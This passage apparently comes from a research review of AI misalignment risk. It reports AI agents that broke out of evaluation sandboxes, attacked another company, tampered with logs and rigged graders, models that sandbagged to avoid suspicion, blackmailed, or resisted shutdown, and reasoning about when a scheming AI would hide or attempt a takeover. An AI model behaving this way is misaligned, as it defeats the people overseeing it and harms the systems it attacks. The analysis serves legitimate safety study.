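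A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose mistakes are entirely random scores 1. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions, even when researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and often less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

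The two studies are compatible, because a model can behave more consistently while randomness causes a larger share of the errors it still makes. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 25%. If a larger model has 0.05 of each, its variance is half as large, but its error-incoherence is 50%. The larger model could also have perfectly stable preferences while making random mistakes in a long calculation.

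Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, so this prediction also came before the main experiments. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a wrong goal. That is reasonable for tasks like the ones they tested, but exams and coding problems rarely give a model a rival goal. The researchers also found that combining several attempts makes errors more coherent, which may matter because companies increasingly run many agents together.

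### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The company ran each agent in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. But about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

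According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then investigated and concluded that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any problem in the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

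This was power-seeking, and it happened without anyone inventing a threat of replacement. Reward-seeking explains it better than zeal for the task does, because the task was to find real security flaws and the agents worked on getting credit without finding them. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to find out how the scorer works, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to raise its count of games won without playing.

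Reward-seeking and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations here, since the agents seem to have wanted access for the sake of the score. The incident is therefore better evidence that AIs will take power when it helps with an assigned test than that they want power for goals of their own. About 700 agents pursued the same unintended aim for days, which is hard to describe as an industrial accident and suggests that the errors of many agents working together need not be random.

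On July 19, shortly after the investigation's main period, five agents built on other agents' work to reach OpenAI's own research computers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, so they were again targeting the scoring.

The agents' motives are less certain than what happened. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the report's opening, reposted by beSpacific (2026), indicates that OpenAI could remove information before publication. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. METR has called on companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, including what motives drove the agents and how those arose from training and deployment conditions.

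Barnett and colleagues partly predicted this kind of behavior. In November 2025 they named flattery and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, as the most plausible future risks, because both already existed. They did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate on cheating or attack another company. Yudkowsky and Soares had also cited cheating on coding tasks as a sign of unintended drives, so the break-in is much stronger evidence that companies cannot easily prevent such behavior than it is for either theory over the other.

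Anthropic's models also broke into real systems that summer, for what seem to be different reasons. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases from the company's security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called this behavior misaligned but found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases.

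Eagerness to complete the task explains Anthropic's cases better than power-seeking does. The models were told to attack something and were falsely told that nothing was real, so a human security tester might have made the same mistake at first. A careful tester would have stopped when the evidence changed. The cases are evidence against the view that current training reliably produces that kind of care, and the same behavior would be dangerous in a more capable system whatever the motive. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, so an outside investigation would be stronger evidence.

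### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim that AIs have alien drives partly on six examples of recent misbehavior. Most of these examples can plausibly be explained without alien drives or a wish for power.

| Example on their list | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmails, schemes, writes worms and leaves itself messages | Zeal for a goal, or imitation of stories |
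| Several models choose to kill a person to save themselves in a hypothetical scenario | Role-play |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheats on coding tasks | Reward-seeking |
| Grok makes antisemitic remarks and calls itself "MechaHitler" | Imitation of people online |
| ChatGPT becomes extremely flattering after an update | Training that rewarded flattery |
| Chatbots drive users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | The same tendency to agree with users |

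Only the blackmail and the hypothetical killing clearly involve self-preservation. The other cases are evidence about whether companies get the behavior they want, which is the subject of the argument from proxies.

Barnett and colleagues, who think the list shows human drives, add that such behavior is rare. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested making people more intelligent, and argue that if superintelligent people would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people should be too. Whether such AIs would be acceptable depends on which people they resemble.

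Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models behave very strangely when people give them unusual inputs designed to get around their training. They take this as a sign of how an AI might behave once it is smarter and in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate among inputs chosen to confuse it. This is a fair objection to forecasting from such behavior, but it does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, which began during an evaluation without anyone trying to provoke it.

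The tests of self-preservation are more useful for this dispute than the list, because human and alien drives should lead to different behavior. Most people would object more to being killed than to leaving a math test unfinished. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse, resisting a shutdown that interrupted its work but accepting one that came with permanent replacement, as long as the instructions were clear. Few people would volunteer to be replaced by someone worse at their job, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Preferring a successor from one's own company and protecting other AIs from shutdown, however, look much more like human loyalty. The theory that models learn some habits from humans and others from the way companies reward them fits these results better than purely human or purely alien drives do.

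## Optimization pressure and measurable drift from intended goals

The argument from proxies is about the habits that models learn from how companies reward them. It holds that selecting harder for a high score on a proxy eventually reduces what the proxy was meant to measure. People often support it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

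The adage is compatible with a much milder claim, that a rising score overstates the improvement. Suppose a proxy equals the true value of an answer plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Choosing the highest-scoring answers partly selects for lucky errors, so on average only half of any gain in the score is real. That share stays the same however strong the selection is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the true value can't fall if errors of this kind are the only problem. Anyone who argues that it will fall therefore has to identify another flaw in the proxy.

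### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people care about. Its example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, which the paper models by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only those two.

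Suppose the site starts out with little revenue and engagement, and that no amount can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first, because giving up a little diversity brings in a lot of revenue. After the best point, the lost diversity outweighs the added revenue, but the system keeps giving up diversity because the proxy is still rising.

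The theorem generalizes this. Let *U*(*s*) be the value to people of a state of the world *s*, which is possible exactly when *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute people care about, so more of any attribute is always better but uses up limited resources. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. A robot increases the proxy as far as possible, and nobody ever changes the proxy or stops the robot.

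Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that for every level *u*, the possible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than *u*. Strongly diminishing returns to every attribute can guarantee compactness. They prove that for any *u*, however low, the robot will end at or below *u* if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever method the robot uses and whichever attributes the designers include. The compactness assumption is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxies do not lead to this result.

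This is a convergence argument with explicit conditions, two of which matter most for the dispute about AI. First, the loss is unlimited only if something the proxy omits can become extremely bad. In the website example nothing omitted can, so the users end up with a worse site and not a catastrophe. Second, the designers must never intervene. If they replaced the proxy when results were at their best, the decline would not happen.

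Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can work. At each step, the designers add to the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. The true value then rises until the attributes are about equally worth improving. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere when they change its instructions. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to meet these conditions, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to violate the last two. The argument from proxies relies on instrumental convergence for a reason to expect interference.

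### A curve with a peak

The theorem forecasts only the endpoint, not how much optimization it takes before things get worse. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured that amount for language models.

The researchers needed to know the true value of thousands of answers, and asking people would have been too expensive. They instead used a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

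They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores adjust the model's weights. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root *d*. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

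With *R* as the gain in gold score, these formulas fit the results:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constant *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls to zero when *d* is 10. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before optimization.

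Someone could forecast that peak long before reaching it. The gain is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 1.6 at *d* = 2. If the formula holds, those two measurements are enough to calculate *a* and *b* and predict that the decline will begin at *d* = 5. Reaching that point by best-of-*n* would require the model to write about 200 billion answers to every question, so the forecast would be valuable even if checking it directly were impractical.

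Gao and colleagues tested an advance prediction of this sort. They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2, and the formula still fit the results. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for this kind of advance prediction in 2021, though this one concerns scores on ordinary requests, not the behavior of a superintelligence.

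Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and *a* and *b* mostly changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the model being optimized had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the proxy overstated its quality by almost the same amount. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a proxy more, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models are tiny by the standards of 2026.

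Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating the curves to stronger systems. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they thought the pattern might not hold once models could. They also treated the gold model as the truth, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the answers people prefer and the answers that are good for them.

### How the curves have held up

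*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fits about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seem more dependable than either exact equation, which matters when extending the curve far beyond the data.

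Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that continued, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain, but under either one, each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

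Their mathematical model also shows that a decline in true value is avoidable in principle. If the proxy scores every answer at its expected true value, given the available data, optimizing it harder never lowers the true value on average. The gain levels off when the data can't distinguish better answers any further. With real proxies, true value declines because their scores for unfamiliar answers are overconfident. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were usually better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

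*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about a similar model. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, an agent that optimizes a goal defined over a very large set of possible outcomes will, with high probability, perform catastrophically. That result applies to agents that can choose among outcomes in the world, a far greater power than choosing among several thousand answers to a question.

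### From cheating to caring about the grader

Since 2022, attention has moved from how far scores fall to what models learn while trying to raise them. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, which is unintended behavior that earns a high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which is working out what will earn a high reward and acting on it. People often confuse the two. In a well-known video game experiment, a boat went in circles to collect points, which was reward hacking by a program that had no concept of reward. A model that could rig a test, but does the work honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating, is reward-seeking without hacking.

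A reward-seeking model that looks honest is harder to detect, because it behaves exactly like a model that wants to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would work less well, because the model might not believe them or might recognize a test.

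The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still tended to favor the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of the training run behind OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, though the increase was smaller and less certain on some tests than on others. Little changed when the conflict was between two of those three. This is good evidence that the increase isn't simply due to later versions absorbing documents better, because that should have affected every pairing.

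Another test gave the model a reason to lie. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required the tool.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Promise broken, early version | Promise broken, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted results, so that belief barely changed its behavior. The belief that the grader wanted honesty did change it. The model could keep a promise, and usually did when it expected a reward for doing so.

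These results give the argument from proxies a quantity that researchers can track during training, which Bostrom's claim about intelligence and power-seeking lacks. So far, though, they come from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light or too narrow to produce it. Proponents who think so should be willing to estimate how much training would be enough.

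### Why varied training might matter

Researchers have begun to build a theory that could supply such estimates. It borrows from the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If a trait passes on unchanged, then

change in its average = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The flattering answers are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%, and training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its accuracy. The share of flattering answers then rises by the covariance between flattery and correctness (0.05) divided by the average accuracy (0.5), which takes it from 50% to 60% in one round. After another round it is 69%. Nobody rewarded flattery, which spread only because it accompanied correct answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*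 (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simple simulated learner, where traits that correlate positively with reward become more common and those that correlate negatively become rarer. It then tests this equation on small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

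One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a company trains an AI on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about a hundredth as often, while the habit of working out what will score well is reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and explores it in a toy model. In that model, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The diversity required follows an approximate power law, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the required diversity by a roughly constant factor.

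Trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so training in varied environments doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over good behavior. Reward-seeking gets a higher reward only when the grader rewards something people don't want, which happens often enough to matter. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

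If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should therefore grow with the variety of training and shrink as graders improve. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with the same computing power, varying the number of kinds of task from ten to a thousand and the rate of grading errors, and then measuring reward-seeking in each copy with Højmark and colleagues' method. It would count against the hypothesis if variety made no difference, and there would be less reason to hope that ordinary repairs will be enough if reward-seeking stayed the same with better graders.

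### When cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research that suggests reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in training documents or in prompts, and then trained it on coding environments from the company's production systems that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and fake good behavior, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. When it worked on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

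Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it used tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Højmark and colleagues describe this remedy as partial.

The study is evidence that rewarding one behavior can also produce others that developers didn't reward. It fits the theory that models generalize from what an action seems to mean, so a model that breaks rules comes to act like a rule-breaker in general. On that theory the spread isn't inevitable, and in the study a sentence of context prevented much of it. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the study is better evidence of what cheating can lead to than of how often ordinary training leads to the same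 outcome.

Reward hacking also seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. In one comparison of coding styles, the grader's supposed preference shifted this version's behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

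### From a falling score to losing control

A falling gold score means worse answers, such as overlong essays. Companies can stop training before answers start getting worse, provided they can measure quality more accurately than the proxy does. The curves alone therefore give little reason to expect catastrophe. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the problem grow as models become more capable and that people fail to correct it in time.

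Evidence is mixed on whether drift grows with model size or over the course of training. Model size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment, while reward-seeking increased during o3's training and did not appear in Olmo's. More capable models still cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how a test was scored. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives centered on doing well in training and evaluation could eventually lead AIs to disempower people, but it calls that analysis speculative and today's misalignment "still somewhat incoherent".

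Optimists can point to failures that developers noticed and corrected. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for bad behavior. Under their first two reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They switched to a judge that compares two investigations, and added harmless models to the training so that false alarms would lower the auditor's score. The resulting auditor matched a much stronger model and almost never raised a false alarm.

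Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also worked on a test not used in training and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Barnett and colleagues would expect this result, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory that every repair fails as soon as the situation changes.

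Somebody could measure all of those failures. Suppose a model has 90 faults that are easy to see and 10 that are hard to see, and that each round of repairs removes 80% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones. After three rounds, about 8 of the 100 faults remain, and about 7 of them are hidden. Optimists and pessimists would both be right, because the model has improved enormously but its good test results are now poor evidence about the faults that are left.

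Attempts to fix a model could also teach it to hide its faults. If developers penalize the cheating they catch, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating where they won't look. Højmark and colleagues argue that this makes reward-seeking especially hard to remove. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training can't favor the better motive. They cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic caught this partly because the model had written down its reasoning.

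The two accounts of repair predict different results in an experiment that researchers can already run. They could take a model that cheats, train the cheating away, and repeat the test with fake documents about the grader. If the repair changed the model's goals, its behavior should depend much less on what it believes the grader rewards. If the repair only taught it which kinds of cheating get caught, the model would stop cheating on the usual tests but still break its promises whenever it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

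## Arguments that predict no warning

Some proponents of the argument for catastrophe think AI systems could look safer and safer as they improve, right up to the one that takes over. Developers already face a smaller version of this problem when they train a model to stop cheating, because they can't be sure that they have changed its aims. If the proponents are right, years of good behavior would not show that the danger is small. This argument sounds to skeptics like an excuse for having no evidence.

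Proponents give three main reasons to expect no warning before a catastrophe. A capable system with bad aims might behave well until people could no longer stop it, dangerous abilities might arrive suddenly, or today's systems might be too different from later ones to provide much evidence about them. These reasons imply different things about what people should see beforehand, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

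### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of an AI that bides its time. Bostrom imagines a future in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgment, so engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in isolation. It becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out, and it destroys them.

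Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI cooperates, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. In this pattern, greater intelligence makes an AI safer while it is dumb but more dangerous once it is smart.

The AI need not be deceiving anyone at the start. Bostrom describes one whose only goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and charming. Later it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then its good behavior is sincere, and there is no hidden plan for anyone to find.

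In another variant, the AI malfunctions on purpose. It expects its developers to shut it down and build a successor with similar goals, so it fails in a way that makes them think they have learned something and trust the next system more. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if an AI with bad aims might either behave well or break down to reassure people, neither observation is strong evidence for or against the theory.

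### Wanting power, hiding it and winning

Whether a treacherous turn comes without warning depends on the order in which AI systems reach three levels of ability. At one level, a system plans well enough to see that power over people would serve its aims, and begins to seek it. At another, it can reliably hide that it seeks power. At the third, it would succeed if it tried to take power. Suppose that systems improve steadily, and that any system that wants power but can't hide this will either try to take it or visibly plan to.

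| Order in which systems reach the levels | What people see |
|---|---|
| Want, hide, win | Open attempts, then calm, then catastrophe |
| Want, win, hide | Open attempts until one succeeds |
| Hide, want, win | Calm, then catastrophe |
| Any order with winning before wanting | Calm, then catastrophe |

Early failures therefore occur only if wanting comes first, which it does in two of the six possible orders. The AI with the electrodes gives no warning because, by the time it has the idea, it can already either hide the idea or carry it out.

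In 2021, Yudkowsky told Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, that he put a probability of more than 50% on an AI working out that it could gain by taking over before it realized that it should hide this. He also predicted that its developers would respond to this warning by training away the visible plotting, and would mistake the calm that followed for success.

The levels are less sharp in practice. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that systems would hide perfectly while they still make mistakes at everything else. He adds in the comments that companies will run many copies of many models, so people might catch some of them even if each copy calculates correctly whether to escape. If a system gave itself away once in a million opportunities, ten million opportunities would produce about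 ten slips, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. That calculation assumes the slips are independent, but copies of one model may all make the same choice. People would also have to recognize the slips.

A system might also try early if its developers are about to replace it, because it then has little to lose. If it values its present prospects at 0.05, success at 0.9 and failure at 0, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 6%. But it would lose less by waiting if it expected its successor to share its aims. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked Barak to suppose that all scheming AIs were allied in this way. If they learned to hide long before they could win, researchers could study only the ones too weak to hide, and those might differ in important ways from the ones that mattered.

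Another participant considered an AI whose chance of winning rises by one percentage point a day and that attempts a takeover at 23%. If its developers tricked it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and would probably fail. But if it waited for 99%, the same trick would lead it to try with a 94% chance of success. Developers can therefore learn something from provoking early attempts if the AI is willing to gamble, but much less if it is patient.

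### Evidence about the order

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems misbehave before they can reliably hide it. *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, a thread on Physics Forums, summarizes METR's report on models from early 2026. METR's researchers did not think any of the models could hide evidence of going rogue on a larger scale, but they warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tampered with logs, but investigators reconstructed much of what the agents did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, rated the year's incidents at Level 2 on a scale of loss-of-control warnings that runs from 0 to 4.

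The trend toward safer behavior that Bostrom imagined has not been steady either. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that more capable models schemed more on average in its tests, although some schemed less on particular tasks.

AIs may also make clumsy attempts to gain power. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could leave models with a tendency to seek power whether or not it helps them. Models are very good at tasks with checkable answers, such as hacking, and may be much worse at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. Such a model could carry out a dangerous attack as part of a plan that has no chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before that of AIs seeking power rationally.

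None of this proves that wanting comes first. The July agents seem to have been pursuing a score, so their behavior is better evidence of how well agents hide than of whether they want power. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, also warns against taking models' written reasoning at face value, because models sometimes invent reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer. People can also count only the failures they find, so discovering a hundred plots would show that some systems hide badly without ruling out others that hide well.

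There are signs that models are getting closer to being able to hide. Paul Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

It is also unclear whether a large group of AIs would keep a secret. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a run in which Google DeepMind's math agents found a way to cheat. About 9% exploited it and another 5% hesitated before joining in, but 24% refused and raised the alarm, for example by filing bug reports or warning the other agents. The remaining 62% never noticed. A conspiracy would not last long if a quarter of the agents reported it. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried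 to report or stop the swarm in July. The foundation suggests that those agents may have been easier to influence because they were already misbehaving.

If these systems count as misaligned, it can't be true that every misaligned AI behaves well until it can win. Yudkowsky's 2021 version of the claim could still be true, because it allows for an early stage of open misbehavior. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get."

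Under Yudkowsky's version of the argument, the misbehavior will stop, but people who expect developers to fix it predict the same thing, so both sides could claim to be right if it does. Proponents who expect it to stop should therefore say now roughly how capable they think models will be when that happens, and how they would tell whether developers had actually fixed the problem.

### The coworker's cookies

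Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make any kindness suspect, such as a coworker bringing in homemade cookies. One could even claim that most possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous.

A hidden motive is not more likely just because it is possible. But an AI's friendliness is weaker evidence of good motives than a coworker's, because the AI was trained by rewarding millions of friendly sentences.

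Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) borrows a better-fitting analogy from Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child invents. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child for now, and some want to steal the money. All of them will be nice in the interview, so the child needs some other way to choose, though niceness is no reason to suspect an applicant.

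Karnofsky divides the difficulty into four problems:

- Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but investigators later found that he had been doping. Similarly, if a new training method leads to fewer reports of deception, a model may have become more honest, or it may deceive more skillfully or only when it won't get caught.
- King Lear gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him, and they turned on him once they had it. An AI might behave well while people are in charge and differently once it could take over.
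- Researchers who study today's AIs to learn about later ones are like doctors who can experiment only on mice.
- AIs far more capable than people may be as hard to prepare for as visitors from another planet.

The mice problem has become less serious since 2022. Karnofsky wrote then that hardly any AI seemed to deceive its supervisors in the way he feared, and he expected this obstacle to be temporary. Researchers now have many examples to study. The Armstrong problem has become worse for the same reason. With more deception to train away, researchers have more chances to think they have removed it when the AI has only learned to hide it.

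These problems make good behavior weak evidence of safety, but they don't make it evidence of danger. If proponents also cite bad behavior as support for their theory, then by the rule that Turner applied to MIRI, a clean record must count against it, though perhaps only a little. Suppose the theory implies a 20% chance of serious open misbehavior in a year and a rival theory implies 10%. Misbehavior would double the odds on the theory, while a clean year would reduce them by only 11%. Six clean years in a row would halve the odds.

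Yudkowsky and Soares can treat blackmail in a test as strong evidence for their argument, but they must then treat politeness as at least weak evidence against it. If a proponent instead expects AIs with bad aims to hide them from the start, each incident of open misbehavior counts slightly against that theory, because it predicts fewer such incidents than if AIs were merely unreliable.

### The sharp left turn

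In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave a different reason why there might be no warning, which does not require an AI to pretend. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations it trained on, much as people could build rockets although evolution never selected anyone for rocketry. He expects that the good behavior developers trained into it will not carry over in the same way. Soares calls this the *sharp left turn*, and it need not involve an AI redesigning itself.

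His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so almost any kind of training pushes a system toward general ability, while nothing pushes its goals as strongly toward what people want. He also thinks a more capable system will notice that some of its trained restraints, such as accepting shutdown, get in the way of its goals.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters remove it from play, and answers moral questions correctly. Its developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to new areas and the restraints on it fail. Soares predicts that systems will improve on measures of alignment before such a change, giving people "a false sense of security".

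He asked whether this was unfalsifiable, and replied that he was saying in advance which results would not reassure him so that nobody could later accuse him of ignoring them. He conceded that skeptics are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late, because most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared. He would change his mind if people came to understand intelligence well enough to undermine his model, and he might if AIs passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say which levels.

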